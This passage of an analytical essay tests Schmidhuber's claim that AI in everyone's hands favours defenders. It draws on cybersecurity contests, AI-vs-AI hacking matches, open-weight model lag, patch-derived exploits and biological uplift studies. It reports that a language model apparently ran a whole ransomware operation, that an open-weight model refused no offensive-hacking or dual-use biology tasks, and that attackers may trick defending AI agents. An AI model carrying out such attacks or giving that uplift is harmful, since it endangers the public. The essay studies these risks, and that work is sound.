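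Schmidhuber would presumably reply that openness helps defenders. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says this is often true for ordinary software, because publishing code and disclosing flaws tends to help the people who fix it more than the people who attack it. But the paper also cites Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, who tentatively conclude that publishing AI models will increasingly favor attackers as the models grow more capable. It adds that publication helps defenders less when solutions are hard to spread, as in the hospital's case.

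Some defensive work also requires offensive tools. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should run AI agents that attack their own systems to predict which flaws real attackers will exploit. This seems sensible, but the agents would be just as useful to attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI defenses may speed up offense for this reason, and that the effect on the balance between the two can be hard to predict.

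Bengio had answered a version of the majority argument in his 2023 FAQ, which held that wide access would produce a diversity of safe AIs, hopefully in the majority, that could fight a rogue one. He agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help. He also agreed that AI could help defend against criminals, for instance by detecting new pathogens and tracking fraud, but thought this would probably require safe and aligned AI first, along with much more research. A defender who puts an unreliable AI in charge of a power grid's security adds another risk. Bengio therefore wanted access restrictions only for superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe.

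He worried most that the AIs might not be comparable. Someone might find an algorithmic improvement that, combined with the huge amounts of data and computing already in use, produced a major jump in intelligence. The people in charge of that system would then have "something like dynamite in their hands", and he wanted them to work under strict procedures, with a committee deciding what to ask the system in its first tests. After such a jump, the two sides would no longer have similar tools, even if everyone else caught up later.

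Schmidhuber can reasonably answer that no company has kept a lead for long, and that the first holder would more likely be a large laboratory than a terrorist. But even then, safety would depend for a time on who that holder was and how careful they were, and a majority of good actors elsewhere could do little about it. A lead of a few months could be long enough to do irreversible harm if the jump is large enough, and nobody knows in advance how large it will be.

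### The historical record

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offense and defense has rarely changed much, even during technological revolutions, which lends Schmidhuber a different kind of support. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. American military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as expected given economic growth and the rising share of the economy that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

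Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers need good security themselves. A technology that makes attack easier therefore makes everyone more vulnerable, including the people who use it.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI policy and law, replied that deaths in war do not measure the balance between attack and defense. When defense is strong, wars may last longer and kill more people, as in the First World War. He thought changes in territory might be a better guide, and observed that four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, surely far more than the four largest political units did 100,000 years ago. He also argued that a temporary advantage can do permanent harm. Stronger societies have conquered or wiped out many others, and a later return to the normal balance would not have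 helped the victims.

O'Keefe was writing mainly about a hostile AI, which might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, for example, the machines might survive while humans died. Tabarrok's explanation has the same gap for some human attackers. A terrorist who is willing to die, unlike a state, has no population to protect from a plague he releases. O'Keefe's argument that the worst wars are getting deadlier is weaker. A commenter pointed out that death rates in war are too erratic to establish such a trend, and O'Keefe later said he had moved significantly toward the commenter's view.

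The trend in harm could stay flat even if the balance shifted toward attackers, as long as societies responded with more police, better locks and larger security budgets. Schmidhuber could fairly cite that as a success for the majority, but it would show only that societies can adapt to new technologies when they have time.

Speaking of *the* offense-defense balance is also a problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer "an" offense-defense balance, because each one depends on a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors. Lohn thinks a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable even within computer security. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that one AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another. An average over several centuries of war could stay flat while a few kinds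 of attack became much easier. An individual's power to do harm could also grow while the balance between states stayed the same. One reader of Tabarrok's article gave the example of rapid-fire guns, which have greatly increased how many people a lone killer can shoot in a given time.

### Nuclear weapons as a test of the argument

Schmidhuber used the history of weapons, from sticks to drones, to show that people who use a new weapon soon face it themselves. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern well. The United States had them first, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and several other countries followed. Yet he repeated to Tian that he considers them a far greater danger than AI.

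So in his own favorite example, the spread of a weapon to both sides did not give either a way to stop it. A country that acquires a hydrogen bomb can threaten to retaliate, but it cannot use the bomb to protect its cities from one already on its way. Similarly, a lord who bought a cannon, a weapon that also appears in his history, could knock down his neighbor's walls, but his own walls were no stronger. Deterrence and restricted access have largely provided what safety there is. Bengio points out that nuclear material and bomb-making equipment are hard to get, and that very few people can operate the weapons, whereas anyone can download software.

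Neither deterrence nor restricted access carries over easily to AI in everyone's hands. Deterrence works best against an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Lohn lists the difficulty of quickly identifying attackers as a characteristic feature of conflict in computer networks, and Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of people whom no punishment would deter. Restricted access would disappear if, as Schmidhuber forecasts, everyone owns cheap and powerful AI.

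A defender of Schmidhuber's view could fairly reply that he brings up hydrogen bombs to compare the size of the dangers, not to explain how AI will protect people, and that he can think bombs are worse without contradicting himself. Matching arsenals may also have done some good, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the worry is that one great power will attack another with AI, the fact that both would have it is a real, if uncomfortable, source of restraint.

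Schmidhuber's best answer is that AI, unlike a bomb, can produce defenses as well as weapons. The AI that finds a flaw in a program can also write the patch, and a program that does not change has a finite number of flaws. But this answer relies on facts about software, and the history of weapons does not show that they hold for anything else. Someone making the same claim about engineered viruses would have to show that AI can help people design, manufacture and distribute a vaccine before the virus reaches them.

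## What computer security and biology show

Schmidhuber's reassurance ought to work best in software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA tested whether AI could find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's staff planted flaws in 54 million lines of code, and seven finalist teams ran their systems on that code. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a system proved it had found a flaw by producing an input that reproduced a crash, and repaired the flaw by submitting a correction to the source code.

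The seven finalist systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinals a year earlier, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

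Many accounts give lower figures, 77 and 61 percent, because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the 77 percent figure and credits it to a single system, but it was the combined result of all seven. The difference matters because a real defender is more likely to run one system than seven. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, found 28 flaws and patched 19.

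Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives a rough estimate of how many flaws this leaves an attacker. Suppose an attacker finds 10 of the 63 planted flaws at random. If defenders have applied every patch from all seven systems, 20 flaws remain open, and the attacker can expect to have found 10 × 20/63, or about 3, of them. If defenders have applied only Trail of Bits' 19 patches (and all 19 were for planted flaws), 44 remain open, and the attacker can expect to have found about 7. The real numbers would probably be lower, since flaws that seven systems failed to fix are presumably also harder for an attacker to find. But the contest had no attackers, and nobody had to install the patches.

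Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, did include attackers. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking. Each of the two teams in a match received an identical vulnerable machine, and used one AI agent to defend it and another to break into the opponent's. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches come close to a literal test of what happens when both sides have equal tools. Across the 46 team entries, the results were:

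| Outcome | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defending agent patched a flaw and the services stayed up | 23.9% |
| As above, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The defenders did much better than the attackers until they had to keep their services running, as a hospital or a bank must. The difference was then no longer statistically significant. But the experiment had only 46 entries, with 13 represented in the first row of the table and 7 in the last, so it could easily have missed a real difference and does not show that the two sides were equal.

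The last row also makes defense look worse than it was. Seventy-two percent of the machines were never broken into, including some whose defending agent had patched nothing. However, the defending agents started with full control of their machines, while the attacking agents had only an address. This is realistic for an outside attack, but it gave the defenders a better starting position even though the models were equal.

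### Attacks by AI

Models have improved much since those matches. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. The closest case was in November 2025, when an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that by July 2026 there was a documented case of a language model running an entire ransomware operation, known as JadePuffer. They also cite an autonomous attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance that used an open-source tool. They conclude that AI agents favor attackers in the short term but may give more people access to good defenses in the long run.

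These incidents show that such attacks are possible, not that they are common. Bengio and colleagues think AI has helped make attacks faster and larger, but they could not tell how much it had changed the number of attacks. Better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. So far, attackers have mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had.

The organizations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls "trailing-edge" may have the most to fear. They run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

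The paper argues that many such companies have escaped attack so far because attacks take skilled human labor, and there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals. Suppose a break-in costs a criminal $5,000 in labor and brings in $2,000 on average. The criminal will leave the company alone, however bad its security. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses are no worse. The paper predicts that many companies will spend more on security only after attackers have done substantial damage.

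Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations. He argues that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organization could configure its defenses as well as the best-protected large companies do today. Small organizations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack. Defenders can also run large models on their own computers, while an intruder running one inside a victim's network risks setting off alarms.

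Lohn also explains how having more defenders can itself be an advantage. When one defender discovers a new method of attack, antivirus updates can automatically warn millions of others. Attackers who share their methods risk revealing them to defenders too. A large majority can therefore learn from an attack on any one of its members, at least if the warning reaches the others in time. Lohn also lists effects that favor attackers. For example, AI will produce more code to defend, and attackers may be able to trick the AI agents that defend it.

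### How long defenders keep better tools

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to Happe and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic limited public access to the model, which gives the people who have access a head start over attackers.

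The length of the head start depends largely on *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks ranging from nontechnical work to expert challenges. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

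Schmidhuber's forecast that open models would follow within months has therefore held up well, which weakens LeCun's hope that the good side will have stronger AI. Open-weight models may also be more likely to help attackers, and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

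Defenders get the full head start only if attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime. The attacker in the November 2025 case used a developer's own models. Once a model is on sale to the public, the head start depends on how well its developer can recognize and block misuse.

Lohn notes that updates can require downtime or cause outages, so six months may still be too short for systems that don't update themselves. The British survey suggests that many businesses are slow to update, but it doesn't show how many still have unpatched systems after six months.

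A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could produce working *exploits*, or methods of attacking through a flaw, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The lag of six to seven months gave no protection here, presumably because a flaw is easier to exploit when the fix shows where to look.

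Suppose a defender uses the best available model to find a flaw and publishes the fix on Monday. A user who installs it on Tuesday is safer than before, but one who waits a month may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. The attacker pays the $1,000 once and can then use the exploit against everyone who has not updated. Developers can shorten this delay by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them. AI could help by testing updates faster, which Lohn thinks would probably help defenders more than writing them faster.

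Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview fits LeCun's view better than Schmidhuber's, because any protection it offers comes from defenders having stronger tools than attackers, not from everyone having the same tools. But if open-weight models stay only as far behind as they are now, a restriction like this gives defenders an advantage for only months.

### Why vaccines are slower than patches

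A software company can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost, but a vaccine maker has to produce a dose for each person, and someone has to deliver and inject it. With the mRNA technology used against COVID-19, scientists can already design a vaccine within days of reading a virus's genetic sequence, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would save only those few days.

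Testing takes longer because researchers have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for any side effects to appear. Factories then need time to make the doses. The 100 Days Mission of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within about a hundred days of identifying a new threat. If the number of infections doubles every *d* days, it grows over *t* days by a factor of

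2^(*t*/*d*).

For a hundred days, this gives:

| Infections double every | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 5 days | about 1,000,000 times |
| 10 days | about 1,000 times |
| 20 days | 32 times |

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, so the spread in the first row would not continue for a hundred days if many people already had the disease. But a hundred days is an ambitious target for having a vaccine, and vaccinating most of the world would take longer.

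Defenders can gain a lot by slowing the spread. In the table, lengthening the doubling time from 5 days to 10 reduces the growth about a thousandfold. Quarantines and cleaner indoor air can slow the spread before a vaccine exists, and cleaner air works against many airborne diseases even if no one has identified them. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends steering research so that protective technologies like these advance faster than the ones that make attacks easier.

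Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is one study, and they stress that AI's overall effect on biological risk remains very uncertain.

### How much AI helps a biological attacker

Much of the uncertainty concerns *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. On a test of troubleshooting virology lab procedures, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of experts. But giving good advice about an experiment is different from enabling a beginner to carry it out.

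Uplift trials compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Researchers generally use harmless tasks as stand-ins, since real weapons work could break the law. Bengio and colleagues report that early trials found little or no effect. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, AI without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm such results. None of these trials shows that a beginner could complete a real attack.

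Specialized AI tools for biology are a separate concern because many are already available to everyone. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools were rated as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. According to the article, however, restrictions could also slow scientific progress.

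Physical bottlenecks still provide considerable protection against biological attacks. An attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and even good AI designs often fail in laboratory tests. Happe and colleagues note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while running an AI model for hacking is very cheap. This is a reason to expect far fewer attempts at biological attacks than at cyberattacks, though a single successful biological attack could do much more harm.

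Bottlenecks also give good actors control over things that attackers need, which is more useful than a majority. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are. But an attacker can look for a company that does not check, so this protection depends on nearly all companies taking part.

If an attacker gets past these barriers, early detection can still make the outbreak much easier to contain. If infections double every 5 days, health authorities who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner have a sixteenth as many cases to contain. AI may help them notice it sooner, but they will still need enough tests, staff and hospital beds to act on the warning.
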